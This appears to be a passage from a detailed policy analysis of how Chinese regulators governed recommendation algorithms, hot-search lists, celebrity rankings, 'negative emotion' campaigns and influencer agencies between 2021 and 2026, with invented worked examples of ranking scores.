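Douyin published more than its rivals. In January 2025, during the campaign, it announced ten measures to make its algorithm and content moderation more transparent. On 30 March its president, Han Shangyou, opened the Douyin Safety and Trust Centre website at a national forum for online media. An investor quoted in 王小伟's *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* (2025) called the disclosure unusually extensive for a Chinese platform and noted that Douyin had not explained its algorithm during earlier controversies.

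According to a summary on ganhuoku.cn, the site describes the same basic method as other personalised feeds, predicting users' actions and combining several goals when ranking. Less than a year later, Douyin added an animated demonstration, which 环球网's *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* describes. It takes users through the process that selects videos from more than 100 million uploads a day:

1. The system retrieves a manageable set of candidates, using what engineers call a two-tower model. One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers and another does the same for each video. The closer the two lists match, the better the video's chances.
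2. An "interest clock" adjusts the selection to the time of day, since someone may want news in the morning and comedy at night.
3. A more detailed model, known as Wide & Deep, scores the candidates. Its wide part remembers combinations that have worked before, and its deep part is a neural network that generalises to new ones.
4. The system adds some random variation, so that the feed does not consist only of the safest matches.

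A small invented example shows how the matching and the random variation work. Suppose each list has only two numbers, which happen to stand for football and travel. (Real lists are much longer, and the numbers usually have no such plain meaning.) A user has (0.8, 0.3), a football clip has (0.9, 0.2) and a travel clip has (0.4, 0.9). To compare them, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

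Football clip: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

Travel clip: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59

The football clip wins. If the random step adds 0.2 to the travel clip and nothing to the football clip, the travel clip wins with 0.79. Users of Douyin's demonstration can move a slider to increase the variation and watch the list become more diverse. But the demonstration uses imaginary users, so it does not show how much variation Douyin uses in the real app.

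The software can use the 0.8 even if the company never creates an interest tag called "football". Toner's comments suggested this weakness in rules about tags.

Douyin devotes much of the site to moderation. Machines and staff check videos in up to three rounds of review, and videos that gain more views go through more checks under stricter standards. Douyin also says there that users' own behaviour determines who becomes famous on the app, and that the platform does not force content on anyone.

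These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If popular videos must pass stricter checks, a video's success also depends on what reviewers allow to keep spreading. Zhang Yiming also promised in 2018 that ByteDance would give official media extra distribution, and the Algorithm Provisions require Douyin to promote positive energy. Users may well choose most of the app's stars, but that does not show how the feed treats a state broadcaster's video compared with an equally popular one from another source.

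Outsiders can check some of Douyin's explanation. The general description is credible because the methods are standard in the industry. Users can press "not interested" and see whether similar videos become rarer, and researchers could create test accounts with different habits and compare their feeds. These tests would not reveal the exact weights or the videos that Douyin kept out of the candidate pool. Researchers would also struggle to distinguish promotion by the company from ordinary popularity, because both can make a video spread. The site had more than two million visits in under a year, but visitors cannot use it to audit the system.

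赵 defends limits on disclosure by comparing platforms to carmakers. He argues that drivers need to know a car's safety and fuel consumption but not how to build its engine, so platforms should explain their basic rules and the effects on users without revealing trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument for keeping source code private, but Douyin does not meet the standard the comparison sets. Carmakers publish measured fuel consumption, and Douyin could publish similar figures, such as the share of views that go to official accounts, without revealing any code.

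At the forum where Douyin's site was launched, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that 96% of the hot-search topics on social and current affairs in 2024 came from the media (李政葳, 雷渺鑫 and 周仕兴, 2025, *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). He also said that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten was 90% higher in the second half of that year than in the first. Since 2024 Weibo had run a scheme with media organisations to get more positive-energy topics onto the list and give them more traffic. Media accounts could label their posts with terms such as "official response" or "themed propaganda", and Weibo gave their labelled original content extra weight in recommendations.

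Wang presented this as a service to the media. It is also better evidence of Weibo's priorities than the formula in the algorithm register, which has no term for such support. His figures do not separate the scheme's effect from readers' interest in news, and many current-affairs topics would come from media organisations on any platform.

In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator extended the effort by ordering platforms under its supervision to publish the basic principles, purposes and workings of their algorithms. It collected these disclosures on its WeChat account. The first group included Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and the search company Baidu, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). Article 16 of the Algorithm Provisions had already required such explanations for more than three years.

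### The Internet Society of China's standard

On 24 November 2025, exactly a year after the CAC announced its campaign, the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a standard for how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms. The standard (T/ISC 0091-2025) took effect on 24 December. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, proposed it and drafted it with Kuaishou, Alibaba and three other organisations, including the companies behind the food delivery app Meituan and the ride-hailing app Didi.

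It is a "group standard" (团体标准), which companies adopt voluntarily. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but companies must still obey the Algorithm Provisions that it cites. In the text, 应 marks a requirement for anyone who wants to comply, and 宜 marks a recommendation.

| Subject | Required for compliance | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream values | Recommend good, compliant content more and limit vulgar, poor or illegal content | – |
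| Personal feeds | A convenient off switch, a choice of interest tags and a "not interested" option | A control for how strongly each type of content appears |
| Information cocoons | No highly repetitive recommendations that draw users into addiction | Spread out similar items and keep the feed varied, unless the user has asked for certain types only |
| Public explanations | Basic principles, purpose and main workings, with an update within two working days of completing any official filing for a major change | A prominent place, such as the home page or settings |
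| Hot-search lists | Objective and fair content and order, filtering and manual checks | A list of negative content to keep out |
| Outside checks | Cooperation with regulators | Assessment by third parties |

The standard mainly adds procedure. A senior executive should chair a committee on algorithm compliance, staff should test new algorithms before launch, and the company should keep records of designs, versions, settings and accidents. Inspectors would then have much more to review after a scandal. The standard also includes a control over the strength of each type of content, which is more precise than an off switch but optional.

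The section on hot-search lists calls for an objective and fair order. It also requires platforms to filter out illegal content and anything else unsuitable for wide publicity under policy documents, and to reduce the prominence of reported content once staff have confirmed a problem. This leaves the conflict between Articles 11 and 14 of the Algorithm Provisions unresolved, because a list based only on what users search for would not meet these requirements.

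The standard is in some ways weaker on transparency than the campaign's checklist. It omits the requirement for worked examples of how a hot-search list ranks topics, and it only recommends that companies keep important logs, without mentioning ranks or heat scores. It has a more specific rule for product rankings, which requires shops to explain the ranking factors and clearly mark paid places.

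The standard also recommends measuring a recommendation algorithm's performance by the breadth of content covered, the accuracy of recommendations and users' satisfaction. It sets no targets for these, and breadth could be misleading as a measure of information cocoons. If a thousand users each see videos on only one subject, and every user has a different subject, the system covers a thousand subjects and scores very well on breadth, even though each user is in a cocoon. To detect this, a company would have to measure variety within each user's feed, which the standard does not specifically ask for.

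## 2021 to 2025: Limits on celebrity topics and "negative emotion"

The duties to file and explain an algorithm are the same whatever it ranks. Since 2021 the CAC has also set limits on particular subjects, mostly through campaign notices rather than formal rules. It started with celebrities and their fans, and added anger, fear and pessimism in September 2025.

### The end of celebrity rankings

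Weibo introduced a "star power list" in 2014, separate from its hot-search list. According to Sixth Tone's *Weibo Drops Ranking Lists to Counter Celebrity Culture*, the company scored celebrities on their followers, activity, engagement, social influence and "positive energy". A high rank helped newer stars prove their commercial value, so fans spent hours a day posting and commenting from several accounts each to raise it. Every month the top three names on a list of newcomers moved up to a regional list, and fan clubs spent millions of yuan to get an idol promoted. Another Weibo list ranked fan communities called "super topics". The rapper Cai Xukun held first place there for over a year, partly because his fans had spent close to 10 million yuan on virtual flowers.

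A talent show scandal turned the public against such voting. *Here's how entertainment platforms are responding*, by Ge and Li, describes how viewers of *Youth With You*, on the streaming site iQiyi, could vote by scanning codes inside the bottle caps of a sponsor's milk drink. Some fans bought vast quantities and poured the milk into ditches. The show stopped in May 2021 after a video of the waste spread online. On 15 June, the CAC launched a Clear and Bright campaign against the "chaos" of online fan clubs, according to the Hong Kong student magazine Varsity.

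Weibo withdrew the star power list in early August, hours after the Party's anti-corruption body published an editorial against celebrity culture. Weibo promised a new ranking that would encourage stars to reach fans through their work and charity, but the CAC ruled it out within the month.

Its notice of 25 August 2021, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Control Over the “Fan Circle” Mess* (2021), contains ten measures. Platforms had to cancel all rankings of individual stars and groups. They could keep charts of works such as songs and films, but without performers' names. They also had to remove paid "sign-ins", daily check-ins that earned points for an idol, and stop displaying how much each fan had bought. Online shows could no longer let viewers "spend money to buy votes". Platforms also had to restrict voting by minors and close groups devoted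 to voting, fundraising or gossip.

If a star, an agency or a fan club provoked fights between fans, platforms were to restrict their accounts and reduce all information about the star, or remove it entirely if necessary. A singer could therefore disappear from a platform because of what fans had done.

The CAC let platforms keep their charts of works, but wanted them to give less weight to sign-ins, likes and comments, and more to expert opinion and a work's "orientation" (导向), its political and moral direction. It did not specify the weights.

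| Invented song | Fan activity | Orientation and quality | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idol's new single | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| Ballad from a war film | 50 | 80 | 59 | 71 |

The ballad overtakes the single even though nobody has removed a song or caught a fake vote. Fan clubs now get less for their money, as intended. But whoever scores orientation gains a lot of influence over the chart, and the notice does not specify who that should be.

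The CAC told local officials to treat the work as a matter of online political and ideological security. Wasted milk alone doesn't seem to explain that instruction. The CAC's ban on organising minors for "online assemblies" suggests that it was also worried about how quickly fan clubs could mobilise people. On 2 September the broadcasting regulator issued its own notice, which DigiChina translated as *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Management over Cultural and Artistic Programs*, calling for an industry that loves the Party and the country.

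Companies complied within days. Ge and Li report that Weibo took down its remaining celebrity rankings, renamed over 2,000 super topics and stopped more than 1,000 accounts from posting. Douyin and Kuaishou also dropped their celebrity rankings. QQ Music and NetEase Music removed artist rankings that were not based on how often people streamed the songs, and QQ Music stopped users from buying the same digital album repeatedly. iQiyi's chief executive said the company would give up idol contests and voting outside its app. According to Fudan University's *Is China’s Entertainment Industry Having a Reckoning?*, the data firms Vlinkage and DataWin also withdrew their influence rankings.

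In the campaign's first two months, moderators removed more than 150,000 posts, over 4,000 accounts and 814 topics, Global Times reported. The effect on fans' spending is less clear. One student told Sixth Tone that she was relieved to stop switching between accounts, and called the rankings a way to "brainwash us to spend more money". The leader of a fan group complained on Weibo that nobody gave fans credit for raising money for charity.

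### One topic per star

Celebrities still appeared on the hot-search list after lists of people were removed, because it ranks topics, which can mention anyone. The CAC addressed this in a second notice, dated 26 October 2021 and published on 23 November. The CAC complained that gossip had taken over the front pages and trending topics of some websites, "taking up a lot of public resources", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *Beijing’s campaign to ‘discipline’ celebrities expands to what they can do*.

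The notice's 15 measures include a "negative list" of unwanted celebrity content, which Global Times' *China to establish negative list on celebrity-related content which promotes distorted values* (2021) summarises as abnormal aesthetics, vulgar scandals, blind idolisation and the hyping of comebacks by disgraced entertainers. Chinascope's *China Tightened Control over Celebrity Online Information* describes two other measures, both on placement. Hot-search lists should in principle carry only one item about a given celebrity at a time, and platforms should keep a star's daily life, schedule, family and personal interests out of key positions.

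The one-item limit is unusually easy to check because an inspector only has to count how often each celebrity appears in the top 50, rather than judge whether content conveys "positive energy". The limit applies to each celebrity separately, so a list of 50 items about 50 different stars would comply.

The November notice is stricter about celebrities' private lives than the Ecosystem Provisions, which allow a platform to rank a couple's short joint statement about their divorce first. Under the notice, that statement is family news about a celebrity, and a cautious operator would leave it off the list. The notice has less legal force than the Provisions, but an operator would probably not want to dispute it with the office that inspects the platform.

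On the morning of its release, the news of these limits was itself the ninth-highest topic on Weibo, with nearly 65 million views.

### The penalties of September 2025

Entertainment stayed on the lists. Between 11 and 23 September 2025, regulators penalised five platforms for what they had ranked.

Regulators acted against Xiaohongshu first. Shanghai's internet regulator, acting under the CAC's guidance, found that the app had repeatedly promoted celebrity hype and trivial topics on its trending lists, according to MLex's *China's RedNote platform penalized for content management failures* (2025). Several of the entries appeared prominently, as Marketing-Interactive's *Xiaohongshu penalised by cyberspace authority over ‘trivial’ and 'negative' content* reports. Dawn's *China says imposed punishment on popular social media app Xiaohongshu over content* (2025) reports that officials summoned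 the company and announced "warnings and strict punishment" for the people responsible.

Xiaohongshu was an unlikely first target. *China penalises popular app Xiaohongshu over content* (Yang, 2025) describes the app as mostly apolitical and relatively lightly censored, with users who discuss LGBTQ subjects and the advantages for women of staying single. But the published complaint concerned celebrity trivia on the app's hot-search list, not posts on these subjects.

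On 20 September Beijing's cyberspace office, again under the CAC's guidance, penalised Weibo and Kuaishou. The Indian broadcaster NDTV called the two statements almost identical, but the Chinese versions describe different faults. According to the text carried by the state news agency Xinhua, Weibo had shown large numbers of items hyping celebrities' personal updates and trivia in high positions (高位) on its main hot-search list, while Kuaishou had let such items cluster (扎堆) on its main list and showed a tendency towards excessive entertainment. An operator could therefore be penalised for ranking celebrity items too high or for showing too many together, though the regulator did not specify a limit.

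Both companies received the same sanctions: a regulatory summons, an order to correct the problem by a deadline, a warning, and strict treatment of the staff responsible. Neither was fined. A Pakistani newspaper printed Reuters' report under the headline *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025), but the report itself lists only the summons, warnings and corrections. A local news site in Jiaozuo, Henan province, dates the Xinhua notice 20 September 2026. This is probably an error rather than a second case, since Li reported the same penalties on that day in 2025.

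Weibo and Kuaishou both publicly accepted the criticism. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that Weibo set up a task force and promised to upgrade its algorithms, improve its complaint channels and favour topics of public value over celebrity trivia. Kuaishou formed a correction team and promised more varied trending topics.

Weibo's chief executive had reported in March that the media accounted for a high share of hot-search topics, but that figure covered only social and current affairs. Weibo could therefore give news organisations a great deal of help and still fill the top of its list with topics about actors.

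Toutiao and Alibaba's UC browser followed on 23 September. Caixin Global's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) counts them as the fourth and fifth platforms that month and reports that the platforms, including Xiaohongshu, pledged to correct the problems. MLex's *China warns ByteDance's Toutiao over harmful online content* (2025) reports that Beijing's regulator found harmful material on Toutiao's trending list and related topics in prominent places on its landing pages. Accounts of the case do not identify the topics.

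Guangdong's regulator objected to UC's unverified entries about violent cases, online bullying and the privacy of minors, rather than to celebrity topics, according to MLex's *Alibaba's UC browser summoned by Guangdong Internet regulator over harmful content* (2025). Caixin Global adds that these "extreme and sensitive negative incidents" appeared in clusters and came from non-authoritative sources. Protecting a child's privacy is a good reason to keep a topic off a public list, but violent crime is also ordinary news, and an operator could most easily avoid the complaint by waiting for the police or state media to report it first. Toutiao and UC each received a summons, a warning, a correction order and notice of penalties for staff.

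Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued order against UC platform over harmful content* names the Ecosystem Provisions as the legal basis in UC's case. The regulators applied only the first stage of the penalties in Article 36 to all five platforms and did not announce a suspension like those of Weibo's hot-search list in 2018 and 2020.

They also stretched the category of harmful information. A star's breakfast or airport outfit is not a scandal, so the regulator can class such trivia as harmful only by treating it as vulgar or using the catch-all item in Article 7. The November 2021 notice had already told platforms to keep stars' daily lives out of key positions.

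### The campaign against negative emotion

On 22 September, between the actions against Weibo and UC, the CAC announced a two-month Clear and Bright campaign against maliciously stirring up negative emotion. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* lists the campaign's four categories.

| Category | Examples from the notice |
|---|---|
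| Antagonism between groups | Tying news to region, gender or identity to stigmatise people; fan attacks over films, comedy or sport; doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details |
| Fear and anxiety | Invented disasters and government announcements; "insider" rumours about the economy; conspiracy theories; fake experts who sell courses on jobs or relationships |
| Violence and hostility | Bloody footage; animal abuse and self-harm; AI-generated material that glamorises violence |
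| Pessimism | Claims that "hard work is useless" or "education is useless"; exaggerating isolated bad cases; memes and catchphrases that encourage people to belittle themselves |

Inspections were to cover trending topics, rankings, recommendations and comments. Platforms had to inspect themselves and close loopholes, and the CAC promised to strictly punish platforms, accounts and influencer agencies in serious cases. The CAC did not limit how many gloomy topics a hot-search list could carry or provide a test for identifying them.

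Much of the campaign is easy to justify, because publishing a stranger's home address or forging an earthquake warning can do serious harm. Two months before the campaign, a Chinese news outlet reported on doxxing groups in which core members chose targets, senior members taught the techniques and angry teenagers did the harassing, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025).

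Pessimism is different because a discouraging post can be sincere and accurate. Suppose a graduate writes that she has applied for 200 jobs without getting an interview, thousands of users reply with similar stories, and "200 applications, no interview" starts to climb the hot-search list. Even if all the stories are true, an official could say that the topic exaggerates an isolated case or spreads the idea that education is useless. The operator could defend the topic by pointing to the word "malicious" in the campaign's title, but it would have to judge the motives of thousands of users within minutes, and dropping the topic is quicker.

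State television encouraged a broad reading of "negative sentiment". According to Global Voices, its online commentary included stories of family trauma, jokes about bizarre bosses and complaints about cheating men. It also objected to the comment "stay single and childless for peace of mind" under a post about a domestic conflict. Operators short of official examples would probably have studied this commentary, although it was a broadcaster's interpretation and not a rule. The Standard's *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown* suggested that the clause on linking events to identity, region or gender could in practice restrict posts about discrimination.

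Within a week, according to Global Voices, platforms banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each. Hu Chenfeng made videos about poverty and prices, and divided consumers into "Apple people" and "Android people". Zhang Xuefeng advised families on university applications, and critics accused him of spreading anxiety about subjects with poor job prospects. Lan Zhanfei filmed his travels around the world, which critics called hedonistic. The fourth, known as Fangzhang, faced accusations of bullying other bloggers.

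The CAC later gave a different account of Zhang's case. *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors* (Xu, 2026) reports that platforms closed all of Hu's accounts for stirring up conflict between groups, but that for vulgar language they suspended Zhang's only temporarily and barred him from livestreaming. The stated reason for Zhang's penalties was unrelated to pessimism about education. The CAC also issued a 13-item list of banned behaviour for influencers around the turn of the year, and urged platforms to supervise the topics that influencers create.

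Some accounts had disappeared before the campaign. Douyin and Bilibili, a video site popular with young people, removed several bloggers who showed a "lying flat" life, which means opting out of regular work and competition. One of them, called "Xiao A is online", travelled around China, slept in internet cafés or in hostels costing 400 yuan a month, and lived on one cheap takeaway a day. His fans described him as cheerful and said he took no donations. The platforms cited only "content violations", so analysts are guessing when they link the removals to negative emotion. If they are right, officials objected to the way of life he recommended rather than to his mood. Global Voices reports that big platforms were meanwhile promoting stories of young people who stay optimistic in badly paid jobs.

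Weibo's largest reported clean-up in these weeks concerned the actor Yu Menglong, who died on 11 September. The authorities ruled his death an accident, but many users doubted the ruling, and some accused well-known figures in the entertainment industry. By 23 September Weibo had deleted over 100,000 posts as unfounded rumours, closed more than 1,000 accounts and suspended comments on over 15,000. Police in Beijing arrested three people. Most of this happened before the campaign began. False accusations of murder would justify intervention in many countries, but the totals do not separate posts that accused named people from those that only asked for a fuller investigation.

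Overseas analysts connect the campaign with the job market. Official youth unemployment was 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since statisticians changed the method in December 2023. NTU's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* (2025) quotes Simon Sihang Luo, a political scientist in Singapore, who told the BBC that young people must face the likelihood of a worse livelihood than their parents had. According to Global Voices, he also warned that suppressing negative emotion could deepen it. The timing fits the job-market explanation, but the CAC said it wanted a more civil and rational internet.

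China Media Project objects to the campaign's method as well as its aim. It asks how officials will tell ordinary negativity from incitement, and argues that vague campaigns let them make examples of a few offenders and frighten the rest. It expects frightened platforms to delete more than they have to. It also predicted that each special action would soon require another. Less than three months after the two-month campaign ended, the CAC announced one for the 2026 Spring Festival. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, reports that it again targeted negative sentiments, this time including "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety". The CAC named trending lists among the places to monitor, and urged platforms to proactively remove harmful as well as illegal information. That is stricter than the Ecosystem Provisions, which do not clearly require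 platforms to delete harmful posts.

### Enforcement totals for 2025

In 2025, the CAC's local branches summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026).

The ratio is weak evidence about hot-search lists, because the totals combine online content with data security and the handling of personal information. A company fined for leaking customers' phone numbers counts the same as one fined for pornography. The totals include no separate figures for hot-search lists, celebrity topics or negative emotion, and they count a platform with hundreds of millions of users the same as a small local website. They also do not show how many of the summonses led to a warning or a fine. The five penalties of September 2025 equal less than 0.1 per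 cent of the summonses, and none of the sanctions announced in those cases was a fine.

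## 2026: Higher fines, new rules for distributors and a redraft of the basic regulation

Regulators announced no fines against the five platforms they penalised in September 2025. On 1 January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for some offences to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). During 2026 the CAC and its partners also issued rules for the agencies that manage influencers, a new draft of the basic regulation on internet services, and an industry pact on information about companies. At the end of November the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the full text of a speech Xi had given a year earlier. These documents differ greatly in legal force.

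| Document | Form | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Law | Binding since 1 January |
| Rules on multi-channel distribution | Departmental rule | Binding since 1 September |
| Internet Information Services Management Measures, new version | Draft administrative regulation | None yet |
| Anti-Cyberbullying Law | Draft law | None yet |
| Pact on business information | Industry pledge | None of its own |
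| Campaign on business information | Campaign notice | No penalties of its own |
| Xi's speech and an article by the head of the CAC | Political direction | None, but officials act on it |

### Fines of up to 10 million yuan

The amendment raised the fines for platforms but barely changed the main content offence, failing to stop and remove banned content. It replaced the old maximum of 500,000 yuan with three levels of fines.

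| Case | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for the people responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 | None |
| Serious, or the company refuses to correct it | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Especially serious effects or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

The highest fine equals about seven hours of Weibo's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The fines on individuals may affect daily decisions more, because a manager could be fined a year's salary for somebody else's post.

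This part of the law mostly does not cover badly run hot-search lists. The new fines apply if an operator leaves up a topic that leads to illegal information, such as someone's stolen medical records. They do not apply if the list fills its top ten places with actors' holidays, which are lawful content, or carries no official content at all. If a company rigs the ranking with its own algorithm, officials would still use the Algorithm Provisions, which set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

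The maximum fine for leaving illegal content online is now 100 times the maximum for rigging a list, so the classification of a post matters more. An operator that cannot tell whether officials will treat a post about a flood as an illegal rumour or merely as "improper" comment has more reason than before to delete it.

Commentators have paid more attention to other parts of the amendment. *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, begins with a new article promising state support for AI research. *2026年度抖音网络法治热词发布* (2026), a report by the Beijing news site 千龙网 on the year's internet-law buzzwords, also puts the AI article before the higher fines.

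### Agencies that manufacture topics

Many popular accounts belong to a multi-channel network, or MCN, an agency that plans, produces and promotes content for influencers and finds them advertisers. An MCN can push a topic up a hot-search list without buying fake clicks. For example, an MCN might have 40 entertainment accounts, each with a million followers. If it invents a story that an actress has walked off a film set and all 40 accounts post it within ten minutes, their followers might produce 300,000 searches, 100,000 posts and 600,000 reads, with an interaction rate of 0.7. Weibo's published formula would then give the topic a score of 700 (in thousands), the same as the typhoon in the earlier invented list. Software that detects fake accounts might find nothing wrong, because the users are real.

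The Provisions on the Management of Multi-channel Distribution Services for Internet Information Content have applied to such agencies since 1 September 2026. The CAC consulted the public on them in January 2025 and adopted them on 29 May 2026, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. It issued them jointly with the police and the regulators of culture, markets and broadcasting. 钛媒体's *全链条治理流量造假、网络暴力* (2026), a business site's summary of a state television report, calls them China's first rules specifically for this trade. The rules cover planning, production, distribution, marketing, promotion and brokerage for public accounts.

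The rules ban 11 practices. Zheng, in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, lists several that bear on trending topics:

- inventing topics that mislead people
- publishing false claims or guesswork
- "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information"
- presenting old news in a misleading way

The first two would cover the story about the actress, because the agency made it up. The third could also cover true information. If the agency had its accounts publish ten old complaints about her together, an official would have to decide whether the collection was malicious, even if every complaint was accurate. A reporter who collects ten old complaints about a hospital does much the same thing. These rules do not target traditional newspapers, but an independent journalist whose account an agency manages would have to consider them.

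The rules also make the agencies easier to find. An agency must register this line of business by name and appoint a manager responsible for content, according to 贵州广播电视台's *多娃彩妞来普法 动静说法Q&A丨《互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务管理规定》对互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务机构提出哪些核心要求？* (2026), a provincial broadcaster's explainer. Platforms must vet and record the agencies they work with. If an agency manipulates accounts or fakes traffic, a platform can warn it, limit its accounts or expel it, and regulators can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to the broadcaster's second item, on penalties. Expulsion is probably a greater threat than the fine, since an agency without access to Douyin or Weibo has little to sell.

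Provincial officials had already begun to communicate the rules. On 31 August, Zhejiang's cyberspace office briefed platforms and agencies, including Alibaba's shopping division, and gave them a checklist for self-inspection. 浙江在线's *浙江召开《互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务管理规定》宣贯会* (2026) reports that officials presented the rules as a way of carrying out Xi's speech of November 2025. At the same briefing, officials banned the 11 practices and encouraged hosts to make "positive" content.

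### The draft of the basic regulation

The State Council issued its Internet Information Services Management Measures in September 2000, nine years before Weibo launched. The CAC published a second draft of a replacement on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and combine duties from dozens of separate rules, including those on recommendation algorithms.

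If the State Council adopts the draft, the bans on rigging hot-search lists and on showing harmful information in prominent places would have a much stronger legal basis, even where it repeats old wording. They would move from departmental rules to an administrative regulation, which can create much heavier penalties.

#### Promotion and prominent places

Article 23 of the CAC's draft, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), "encourages" companies and users to make and spread content that promotes socialist core values, revolutionary culture and traditional culture, shows the nation in high spirits, or highlights China's development. The Ecosystem Provisions use the same wording, whereas the Algorithm Provisions use "shall". Article 23 does not specify where such content should appear.

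Other articles give officials a firmer basis. Under Article 12, people who work in internet services should keep to the correct political direction, guidance of public opinion and values. Article 18 requires companies to have a system for managing the "orientation" of content. An official could argue that a hot-search list with no official content shows that this system has failed. In any case, the existing duty to promote would remain in force unless the CAC repealed or rewrote the Algorithm Provisions.

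Article 25 says that companies may not show harmful information in prominent positions or in "key links" that easily attract users' attention. The Ecosystem Provisions contain the same ban and list nine kinds of harmful information. The draft gives only a few examples:

- hyping major developments and policies
- hyping emergencies
- hyping major legal cases
- content that may harm children's physical or mental health

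The list is open-ended, so celebrity scandals could still count, but three of its four examples concern news. Because a flood is an emergency, an official could call it hype when residents keep asking why the warning came late. Article 25 of the draft does not define hyping or explain how it differs from sustained public interest.

Under the Ecosystem Provisions, a platform can plausibly deal with a harmful post by limiting its spread. Article 27 of the draft requires a company that finds information in breach of Article 25 to "immediately stop transmission" and take measures such as deleting it, blocking it or closing the account. The article uses the same words for illegal information so, read literally, it removes most of the practical difference between harmful and illegal information.

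On a weaker reading, a post by an ordinary user may not itself breach Article 25, because the first paragraph tells companies to take steps to "prevent and resist" harmful information. Article 27 would then mainly require an operator to take a harmful topic off its hot-search list. The State Council could settle this with one sentence. The answer would also affect fines, because the amended Cybersecurity Law punishes a failure to stop content that an administrative regulation prohibits. If the new Measures prohibit the transmission of harmful information, an official could try to apply the fines of up to 10 million yuan to a list full of hyped emergencies.

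The draft is clearer about influential accounts. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a state television report, says that their operators may not produce or spread harmful information. A blogger with millions of followers who exaggerated a court case would break this specific ban, while an ordinary user who did the same would face only the general rules.

#### Rigging, demotion and recommendation

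Article 26 of the draft would forbid "any organisation or individual" from disrupting the order of internet services. The banned methods include fake clicks, votes and comments, the creation of "false public-opinion hotspots", and the manipulation of rankings and hot searches. Unlike Article 14 of the Algorithm Provisions, the draft would cover fan clubs, publicity firms and agencies. It would also require platforms to look for them through abnormal-data monitoring and staff checks.

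Article 26 also lists publishing, deleting, blocking, replacing and "sinking" information, together with algorithmic recommendation, all of which platforms do constantly. The article's opening words limit the ban to acts that disrupt order, so the ban's scope depends on what counts as order. An official can say that Weibo has disrupted the normal display of information if it buries a scandal about a shareholder, as in 2020, but is unlikely to say so if Weibo pins a story about a village teacher at the request of a cyberspace office.

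A separate section on "intelligent information services" covers algorithms and AI. According to a summary by the financial news site 第一财经, *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), companies could not use algorithms to "disrupt" (扰乱) online opinion or evade supervision. The Algorithm Provisions forbid companies to "influence" (影响) online opinion, which conflicts with their duty to promote positive energy. The new verb would remove much of this conflict, because promotion on the state's behalf influences opinion but does not disrupt it in the official sense. But companies and users would know even less about which other changes to a ranking are lawful.

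| Subject | Algorithm Provisions, in force | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approved content | Companies must spread positive energy and show mainstream content in key positions | Article 23 encourages companies and users to spread it |
| Harmful information in prominent places | Left to the Ecosystem Provisions | Banned in Article 25 |
| Who may not rig lists | Companies that provide algorithms | Everyone |
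| Forbidden effect on opinion | Influencing it | Disrupting it |
| Users' choice | Off switch, or an option without personal targeting | No forced use of intelligent information services |
| Highest fine that this rank of document can create | 100,000 yuan in normal cases | No general ceiling |

A rule against forced use might broaden users' choice by requiring Weibo to offer a service without any algorithm, or it might only confirm the existing off switch in vaguer terms.

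The draft also affects topics that rise quickly because people are attacking somebody. Platforms would have to build warning models for online abuse and restrict the traffic of abnormal accounts. Platforms would also have to tell the authorities when views, comments or complaints about such content increase sharply. Officials could then learn of a controversy before it reached the top of a hot-search list. That would help someone whose address people have just published, but the same signals appear when thousands of people criticise a local official.

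On 29 July, the CAC and other agencies released a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law. Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) reports that the draft would require platforms to restrict the recommendation of abusive content and would impose large fines on those that fail to do so. The draft will become law only if the national legislature passes it.

Two legal scholars quoted by 央视新闻 support the revised Measures. Wang Limei of the China University of Political Science and Law says platforms would have to manage content seriously and could no longer rely on "safe harbour" rules, which protect companies that act only after a complaint. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences praises a new blacklist for serious offenders, because companies that spread rumours or sell fake traffic often reopen under another name. The report includes no critical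 opinion and does not address whether the blacklist might also be used to keep unwelcome publishers offline.

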